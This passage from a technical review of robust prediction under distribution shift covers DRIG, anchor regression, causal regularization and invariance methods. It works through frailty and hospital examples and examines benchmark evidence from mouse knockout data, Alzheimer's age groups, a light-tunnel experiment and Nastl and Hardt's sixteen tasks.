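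Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, restate the guarantee. Let S_e be the matrix of second moments (mean squares and mean products) of the noise in environment e, including any shifts. For linear predictors in a linear model, the DRIG objective equals the worst-case risk over all environments whose noise has a second-moment matrix of at most

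S_0 + γ ∑_e ω_e (S_e − S_0).

The shifts may act on the covariates, the target or the hidden variables. The published version assumes that the noise's second moment in every direction is no larger in the reference environment than in the other environments. It therefore suits data with an undisturbed control group better than data from several hospitals with no natural baseline among them.

DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective when environments differ only in their means. Shen and colleagues prove that when variances differ too, DRIG protects against shifts in strictly more directions than anchor regression does. The means of two environments differ along only one direction, but their covariance matrices can differ along many.

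### Shifts that the training environments do not reveal

A larger penalty does not help in a direction where the training environments never differed, because γ multiplies S_e − S_0 in the DRIG bound, and that difference is zero there. The worst-case risk over shifts in that direction depends on an effect that the data do not identify, so we can only give a range for the risk.

Return to the frailty example with data from a single hospital, and let C = 2. For an unknown effect β, the worst-case risk of bX is

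0.5 + 2(b − 1.5)² + 2(b − β)².

The data determine everything in this expression except β. Suppose specialists are sure that a higher load does not reduce severity, so β is at least 0, and that frailty raises both load and severity, so β is at most 1.5.

| Slope | Lowest possible worst-case risk | Highest possible worst-case risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1.625 | 2.75 |

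The slope with the best guarantee is 0.75, the minimax slope for β = 0. If β is 1, this slope has a worst-case risk of 1.75, while an analyst who knew β could achieve a risk of 0.75. Data from a second hospital with a different average load would remove this extra risk. In problems with many covariates, data from environments that shift new directions may therefore help more than data from additional patients in the old environments.

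Noisy measurement of a hidden cause creates a related problem. Oberst and colleagues consider shifts in a hidden variable for which the training data contain a proxy. Suppose frailty, H, shifts and patients fill in a questionnaire whose score is W = H + error, where the error has variance 1. Half of the variance of W then comes from frailty. If we use W instead of H as the anchor, the guarantee covers E[H²] up to 1 + λ/2 instead of 1 + λ. With λ = 2, it covers mean squares up to 2 instead of 3, and the slope is 1.67 instead of 1.75.

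With one scalar proxy the analyst could correct this by doubling λ, but cannot tell from the data how much of the variance of W is error. A second questionnaire, Z, with independent error solves this problem because the covariance of W and Z reflects only frailty. The penalty E[RW] × E[RZ]/E[WZ] then equals the one the analyst would have used with H observed. When the hidden cause has several dimensions, both proxies must respond to all of them. The proxies are needed only for training.

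### Guarantees from second moments

Anchor regression and DRIG derive their guarantees from a linear causal model. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from two training environments with finite second moments and makes no assumption about how the data arise. Neither environment has to be a baseline. This works because the squared-error risk of a linear predictor depends only on the second moments of X and Y.

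Let G_Δ be the difference between the second-moment matrices of the covariates in the two environments, and let β* be a coefficient vector at which the difference in risk, R_1 − R_2, has zero gradient. The method minimises the average training risk plus γ/2 times the penalty

(b − β*)^T G_Δ^+ (b − β*).

G_Δ^+ is G_Δ with its negative eigenvalues replaced by their absolute values. This matters when, for example, load varies more at one hospital and age varies more at the other. The difference in risk then has no minimum, but the penalty still does. As γ grows, the solution moves from pooled least squares to β*.

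The objective again equals a worst-case risk, this time over all distributions whose second-moment matrix is at most the training average plus γ/2 times a matrix built from G_Δ^+ and β*. A Gaussian distribution attains the bound. For the two hospitals that differ in the variance of a, β* = 1, and the objective is the worst-case risk for C = (1 + γ)/2.

β* equals the vector of causal coefficients under further conditions. The mean of Y given its direct causes must be the same linear function in both environments, the average product of each covariate with the causal model's error must also be the same, and G_Δ must be invertible. In a simulation of the chain X_1 → Y → X_2, where one environment shifted X_1 and the other X_2, the estimates approached the causal coefficients (1, 0). Anchor regression with the environment label as anchor did not, because equal average errors in two environments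 impose only one restriction on two coefficients. In another simulation a hidden variable affected X_1 and Y, and the second environment also shifted Y directly. There the estimated limit was (0.44, −0.92), far from the causal (1, 0).

The family of future environments is still restricted, even though the assumptions about how the data arise are weak. The added matrix contributes nothing to the risk of β*, so for any γ the family contains only distributions in which the risk of β* is at most its training average. Suppose the second hospital also has extra variation in severity, independent of everything else, with variance 2. The predictor β*X then has a risk of 1 at the first hospital and 3 at the second. The average is 2, so however large γ is, the family excludes the second hospital, even though it is one of the two training environments.

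Berarducci and colleagues choose the γ with the smallest penalty on held-out data. At the population level, that penalty always falls as γ grows, so with enough data the rule favours the largest candidate value, as it did in both of their simulations with purely covariate shifts. The rule therefore reflects how precisely the data determine β* and does not estimate the strength of future shifts, which C represents in the frailty example.

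### Learning from a single environment

Yang and colleagues try to do without environment labels. They assume that Y = g_0(X) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the causal prediction g_0(X). The average squared error of g_0 is then the same at every value of g_0(X). A predictor that relies on effects of Y often lacks this property. Their method therefore adds a penalty equal to λ times a measure of how much a predictor's average squared error varies with its prediction.

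They interpret the penalty through synthetic environments, which reweight the training patients by their predicted values. The penalised risk equals the maximum, over all such reweightings, of the risk minus a term that grows with the size of the reweighting. For any λ, this term determines how far the worst reweighting departs from the training data. Some reweightings have negative weights. If we allow only those that are probability distributions, the penalised risk is still an upper bound on this maximum.

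In a simulation, Y was 2X_1 plus noise, and X_2 was an effect of Y. Least squares had a test error of 2.86 under the training mechanism and between 8.93 and 13.86 when the mechanism of X_2 changed. With a very large penalty, the new method had an error of about 4.0 in all of these settings, like the causal predictor.

The protection in the simulation comes from recovering g_0, which requires the further assumption that every predictor whose squared error is constant across its predictions is uncorrelated with ε. Knowing one distribution is not enough, in general, to test this assumption. The worst-case result does not explain the protection, because reweighting patients by their predictions leaves the distribution of Y given X unchanged, whereas changing the mechanism of X_2 alters it.

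An objection like the one to Theorem 4 of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, where the family changes with the subset, also applies here. The reweightings depend on the predictor, so each predictor is evaluated on a different family. If all predictors were evaluated on the same set of reweighted distributions, the conditional mean of Y given X would have the lowest risk in every one of them.

The method would not help with the frailty example, because frailty is the noise in Y and is correlated with the load, which is the causal prediction. This violates the method's assumption, although the assumption does permit hidden variables that affect both Y and covariates that are not causes of Y. The example is also jointly Gaussian, and Yang and colleagues show that the error of the least-squares predictor is then independent of X. That predictor's penalty is therefore zero, so the method returns the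 plain regression for every λ. Their simulation used noise with two peaks to avoid this.

### Nonlinear predictors

Most of the guarantees for limited shifts apply only to linear predictors. One can minimise the DRIG objective over neural networks, but the theorem no longer applies. The error of a linear predictor is a linear combination of the noise terms, so larger second moments of the noise mean a higher risk. Yang and colleagues note that this need not be true for a nonlinear predictor. Sola and colleagues approach nonlinear models by learning a representation of the covariates.

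Shifts can also move the covariates outside their training range. If all training loads lie between 0 and 5, two functions can agree on every training patient and differ at a load of 8. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible class of functions, generalising to such shifts is impossible unless a function's values in the training range determine its values elsewhere. Their method, NILE, assumes that the causal function continues in a straight line beyond the training data, and uses an instrument to estimate it. Linear models make a stronger assumption, since they fit a single line both inside and outside the training range.

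## Do these predictors have lower worst-case error on real data?

Researchers can't measure a predictor's risk in every environment of an infinite family, so they hold out a few environments, compute the mean squared error (MSE) in each and report the highest. By this measure, predictors built on a causal model have beaten plain regression in several small studies, all by researchers proposing such predictors. In the largest benchmark, using every available covariate worked better, though the alternatives tested were mainly predictors restricted to causes.

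### Blood counts of mice with a missing gene

The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium has published blood counts for ordinary mice and for mice with one of 13 genes knocked out. Zheng and colleagues treated each knockout as an environment. Their target was the number of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, and the covariates were the counts of five other cell types.

They used ordinary mice and three of the knockouts, and found one mutable variable, the count of large unstained cells. In the graph they learned, lymphocytes affect this count, and both affect basophils. The arrow from lymphocytes to basophils violates the graph condition, so the experiment tests, on real data, a conditional interventional expectation that is not a regression on a subset of covariates. They estimated this expectation by shuffling the mutable count, recomputing the basophils, and fitting a random forest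 to the resulting data.

They then added two of the other ten knockouts to the training data and tested on the remaining eight, repeating this for all 45 possible pairs. Their predictor had the lowest maximum MSE for 36 pairs. An ordinary random forest and the subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues were each best for three. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which searches for the target's direct causes, was best for two. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which searches for a representation of the covariates with the same best predictor in every training environment, was best for one.

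The 45 rounds are far from independent. They all use the same learned graph, and any two share at least six of their eight test knockouts. Each knockout is in the test set in 36 rounds, so an advantage on one difficult gene could in principle account for every win.

Liu and colleagues later used the same dataset, also with 45 splits, and reported a lower maximum MSE for their method than for nine competitors. But their graph reverses an arrow in the earlier one, so that large unstained cells affect lymphocytes. They also describe monocytes as both the target and a mutable variable, although their method assumes that the target's mechanism is fixed. Their check of the graph condition makes sense only if the target is large unstained cells. A predictor can do well with a wrong graph, so the low errors are not evidence that either team found the right mechanisms.

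### Age groups in Alzheimer's disease

Liu and colleagues divided the Alzheimer's data described earlier into seven age groups of 27 to 240 patients and used each group as an environment. They trained on four groups, tested on the other three and ran the experiment three times. Their method estimates the worst-case risk of each stable predictor, E[Y | x_{S′}, do(x_M)], and selects the subset S′ whose predictor has the lowest estimate.

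| Method | Maximum MSE, Alzheimer's data | Maximum MSE, mouse data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax subset | 0.890 | 0.952 |
| Surgery estimator | 1.069 | 1.071 |
| Anchor regression | 1.138 | 1.127 |
| Direct causes (ICP) | 1.176 | 1.291 |
| Plain regression | 1.399 | 1.227 |

The comparison with the surgery estimator is the most informative. No official code was available, so Liu and colleagues built the estimator from their own method and changed the selection rule to choose the subset by its error on two or three of the training environments. The gap between 0.890 and 1.069 therefore comes mostly from how the two methods choose among stable predictors. In the instrument example, too, choosing by training error led to a predictor with a higher worst-case risk.

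Liu and colleagues tried six penalties for IRM but only one for anchor regression, γ = 1.5. In the usual parameterisation this corresponds to λ = 0.5, so anchor regression guarded only against shifts with a mean square up to 1.5 times that in training. It might have come closer to their method with a tuned penalty. Even with the fixed penalty, it had a slightly lower maximum MSE than their method in one of four additional synthetic settings (1.032 compared with 1.046). In the harder of the main synthetic settings, their method tied at 1.079 with IB-IRM, a version of IRM that also compresses the representation.

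Small groups make the maximum noisy. If prediction errors are Gaussian with variance 1, an MSE computed from 27 patients has a standard error of 0.27, compared with 0.09 for 240 patients. The lead of 0.18 over the surgery estimator is smaller than the standard error for 27 patients. Some of the noise cancels because both methods predict for the same patients, but three repeats on the same seven groups are not enough to determine how much.

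One mouse result is hard to explain. The reported standard deviation of the method's MSE, apparently across knockouts, was 0.017, compared with 0.257 for plain regression. If errors were roughly Gaussian, sampling noise alone would produce more variation than 0.017 unless each knockout group had at least about 6,000 mice.

Using only causes as predictors can also raise the worst-case error. In the mouse column, ICP had a higher maximum MSE than plain regression, although the reverse was true for the Alzheimer's data.

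### A light tunnel and a party that chooses the intervention

Researchers can change one mechanism in a laboratory device and know that they have changed it. Kühne and colleagues experimented with a light tunnel from the Causal Chambers, a set of remotely operated physical devices. A lamp with red, green and blue settings shines past three pairs of sensors, and each pair measures infrared and visible light. The target Y is 1 if the first infrared reading is above 12,500 and 0 otherwise. The covariates are the three lamp settings and the readings of the second and third pairs.

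After each measurement of Y, the researchers set an infrared LED and a polarising filter and then took the third pair of readings. The LED raises the third infrared reading, and the filter lowers both readings. The three training environments had 10,000 observations each. The LED and filter settings did not depend on Y in the first, depended on it weakly in the second and depended on it strongly in the third, so the third pair is a mutable effect of Y. In training, the LED changed the infrared reading more than the filter did, so a high reading was evidence that Y was 1.

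A simulated party then chose the new setting for the LED and filter that gave the lowest average prediction over 500 observations. It had up to 49 candidates, some of which switched the LED on when Y was 0 instead of 1. The researchers computed the predictor's MSE on another 500 observations from the chosen setting.

To choose covariates without a graph, Kühne and colleagues tested all 128 subsets of the seven covariates for invariance and predictive accuracy. Only the subset made up of the lamp settings and the second pair of sensors passed both tests. When the party could choose from at least five candidates, the resulting predictor had the lowest MSE, tied with a random forest given the same covariates in advance. It was not the best when the party had only one or two candidates, all close to the training environments. This fits the ordering of the candidates, because the fourth and fifth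 closest turn the LED off but leave the filter on, so nothing offsets the filter's dimming when Y is 1.

The random forest with all seven covariates had the highest MSE when the party had a wide choice. It was also the only predictor whose average prediction the party could change much.

The first causal graph was wrong. Published information about the tunnel suggested that, for fixed lamp settings, readings at different positions are independent, which would make the lamp settings alone the stable blanket. Statistical tests rejected this independence in most training environments. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light. With that cause added to the graph, the stable blanket also includes the second pair of sensors and matches the subset selected from the data. Relying on the first graph would have meant discarding stable information and getting a higher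 MSE even under mild interventions.

The party wanted low predictions, not large errors, so the highest MSE among the 49 candidates may be above the recorded one. The researchers also put the reversals on the list themselves, so the experiment shows what happens to a regression on all covariates when reversals are available, but not how often they occur elsewhere.

US credit scoring provides an example. Some companies charge loan applicants to add them to a stranger's well-kept credit card account. This improves the applicant's credit record without making repayment more likely. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate by Brevoort and colleagues that one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment. A scoring model that ignores these shared accounts is unaffected by this practice, and its overall accuracy does not change significantly. But it is significantly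 less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

### Sixteen tasks where all the covariates did best

The main evidence against causal restrictions comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). Nastl and Hardt collected 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They divided each dataset into domains, their word for environments, and reserved some for testing. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are racial groups.

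They sorted each task's covariates by their relationship to the target, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a covariate causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider set, the arguably causal covariates, also includes those that plausibly affect the target or that both affect it and are affected by it. In five tasks they also identified anti-causal covariates, which are effects of the target. In the diabetes task, education is causal, obesity is arguably causal and high blood pressure is anti-causal.

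Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for their main results. In all 16 tasks, models with every covariate had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal covariates also did better than models with the causal covariates in all 16. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common answer for everybody.

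In seven tasks, causal models lost significantly more accuracy in a new domain than models that used every covariate. They lost less in only one task, predicting hospital deaths, because the causal model there predicted the majority answer.

Methods that search for invariance did not help either. On the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them, IRM and four related methods did not improve on an ordinary model with the arguably causal covariates. Algorithms that look for the direct causes in data usually returned nothing. ICP found causes in one of six tasks. Another algorithm listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is much more plausibly an effect.

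These results are strong evidence against predicting from direct causes alone, but the minimax predictor rarely uses only those causes. The stable blanket also includes stable effects of the target, and the benchmark suggests that including effects improves prediction. In all five tasks with anti-causal covariates, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. In two of those tasks, a model with only the anti-causal covariates did extremely badly in new domains, so even unstable effects can be useful alongside other covariates.

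Nastl and Hardt also ran a check that comes closer to testing the stable blanket. For each task, they drew 500 random subsets of the covariates and looked for any that did significantly better than the full set in new domains. They found a few, all in a task about whether students answer questions correctly, and all of these left out the skill that the question tests. The task on lead exposure in children has only seven covariates, so 500 draws could cover nearly all of its 128 subsets. The diabetes task has 25 covariates and more than 33 million subsets, so the draws would almost certainly miss its stable blanket. The check also covers only regressions on subsets, which leaves out conditional interventional expectations of the kind in the mouse study.

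### Hidden causes that shift

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that models with all covariates do well because there are hidden common causes whose distribution changes between environments. In their view, good predictions then require relationships specific to each environment, and covariates that are proxies for the hidden causes help a model capture those relationships.

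In the frailty example, suppose that bacterial load is X = H + N and severity is Y = X + H, as before, but average frailty at a new hospital is μ instead of 0. Staff also record walking speed, a noisy measurement of frailty W = H + error, where the error has variance 1. Walking speed is neither a cause nor an effect of severity in this model. The regression of severity on load and walking speed, learned where μ = 0, is X + (X + W)/3.

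| Predictor | Risk when average frailty is μ | At μ = 0 | At μ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of setting the load, X | 1 + μ² | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Regression on load, 1.5X | 1/2 + μ²/4 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Regression on load and walking speed | 1/3 + μ²/9 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

The regression with the non-causal covariate is best for every μ, and its advantage grows with the shift. This doesn't contradict the results on minimax predictors, because the causal function is robust only to interventions that don't affect the hidden variables.

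In *When Shifts Happen* (conference slides, 2026), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues compare five training methods using Nastl and Hardt's three sets of covariates. The figures below are percentage accuracies in new environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Worst-group training | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
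| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Penalty on differences in risk (VREx) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Every method does worst with only the causal covariates. Three methods do slightly better with the arguably causal covariates than with the full set. The slides include no dataset name or margins of error, so differences of a point or less may mean nothing. Apart from the poor results with only the causal covariates, the choice of covariates matters less here than the choice of method.

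### Why the studies can disagree

Mild shifts are enough to produce much of the disagreement. In the original hospital example, the plain regression (L + T)/2 has a lower risk than the minimax predictor L at every hospital where the ordering policy a is between 0.38 and 2.62. If a benchmark included only such hospitals, plain regression would do better at every one, even though L is minimax over the full family. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal covariates also gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. In the light tunnel, the invariant subset did better only once the party had enough settings to choose from.

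Nastl and Hardt offer another explanation. They observe that if every domain is a reweighting of every other, the same classifier is best in all of them. This requires the weights to depend only on the covariates. Hospitals A and C are also reweightings of each other, but the weights depend on severity, so the best predictors differ. In datasets where domains differ mainly in which people they include, and the covariates capture those differences, a minimax predictor may offer no extra protection.

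The causal labels may also be incomplete. For the two tasks based on intensive care records, Nastl and Hardt were confident enough to call only five of the 7,491 covariates causal. If a direct cause is missing, the distribution of the target given the remaining causes may vary across environments, so these five may be neither informative nor invariant. Their conclusions held when they tested the effect of putting one covariate in the wrong group, but that test does not cover the omission of dozens of causes, or of causes that nobody recorded.

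In other cases the mechanism that generates the target changes. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less in California. A regression on the causes then changes between environments, even when it includes every cause.

The evidence supports using all covariates by default when the new environments resemble the old ones and nobody can name a mechanism that is likely to change. It supports a causal restriction when such a mechanism is known, as with the filter in the tunnel or the shared credit card accounts. The small studies that favour causal restrictions do not show that they help when an algorithm has to find the changeable mechanisms from a few environments.

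### The highest observed error is not the worst case

None of these studies measured worst-case risk, the quantity the theory is about. Nastl and Hardt report accuracy averaged over all of a task's held-out data, which can hide a failure in one domain. Unlike squared error, accuracy also doesn't depend on how confident a prediction is. Their benchmark is good evidence about typical performance in a new domain but much weaker evidence about performance in the worst one.

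The mouse and Alzheimer's studies report a maximum, but only over about eight knockouts and three age groups. In the hospital example, adding a hospital with a = 10 to hospitals A, B and C raises the plain regression's highest risk from 3.5 to 36.5, and the supremum over all ordering policies is infinite. The maximum true risk over any list of hospitals is a lower bound on the supremum, and without further assumptions it can be lower by any amount.

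Sampling noise, by contrast, tends to raise the reported maximum. If a predictor has a true risk of 1 in each of three groups of 27 patients, the highest of the three measured MSEs will be about 1.23 on average. A reported maximum can therefore overstate the risk in the groups tested while understating the worst case. Noise also raises the maximum more for predictors with erratic errors in small groups, even if they are no more sensitive to a change of mechanism.

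The theorems are about exact conditional means, but experiments test fitted predictors. The MSE of a fitted invariant predictor is the exact predictor's MSE plus the average squared difference between the two. An intervention can increase that difference by moving cases to where the fit is poor. In a nonlinear simulation by Kühne and colleagues, growth in this difference accounted for the whole increase in the error of the regression on direct causes as interventions went from moderate to strong. More training data reduced this problem but did not stabilise the regression on all covariates, whose relationship to the target had changed.

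A fairer test would hold out environments in which a known mechanism changed a lot. Nastl and Hardt point to two candidates in health care where earlier research suggests causal methods may be useful. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and the other is predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system.
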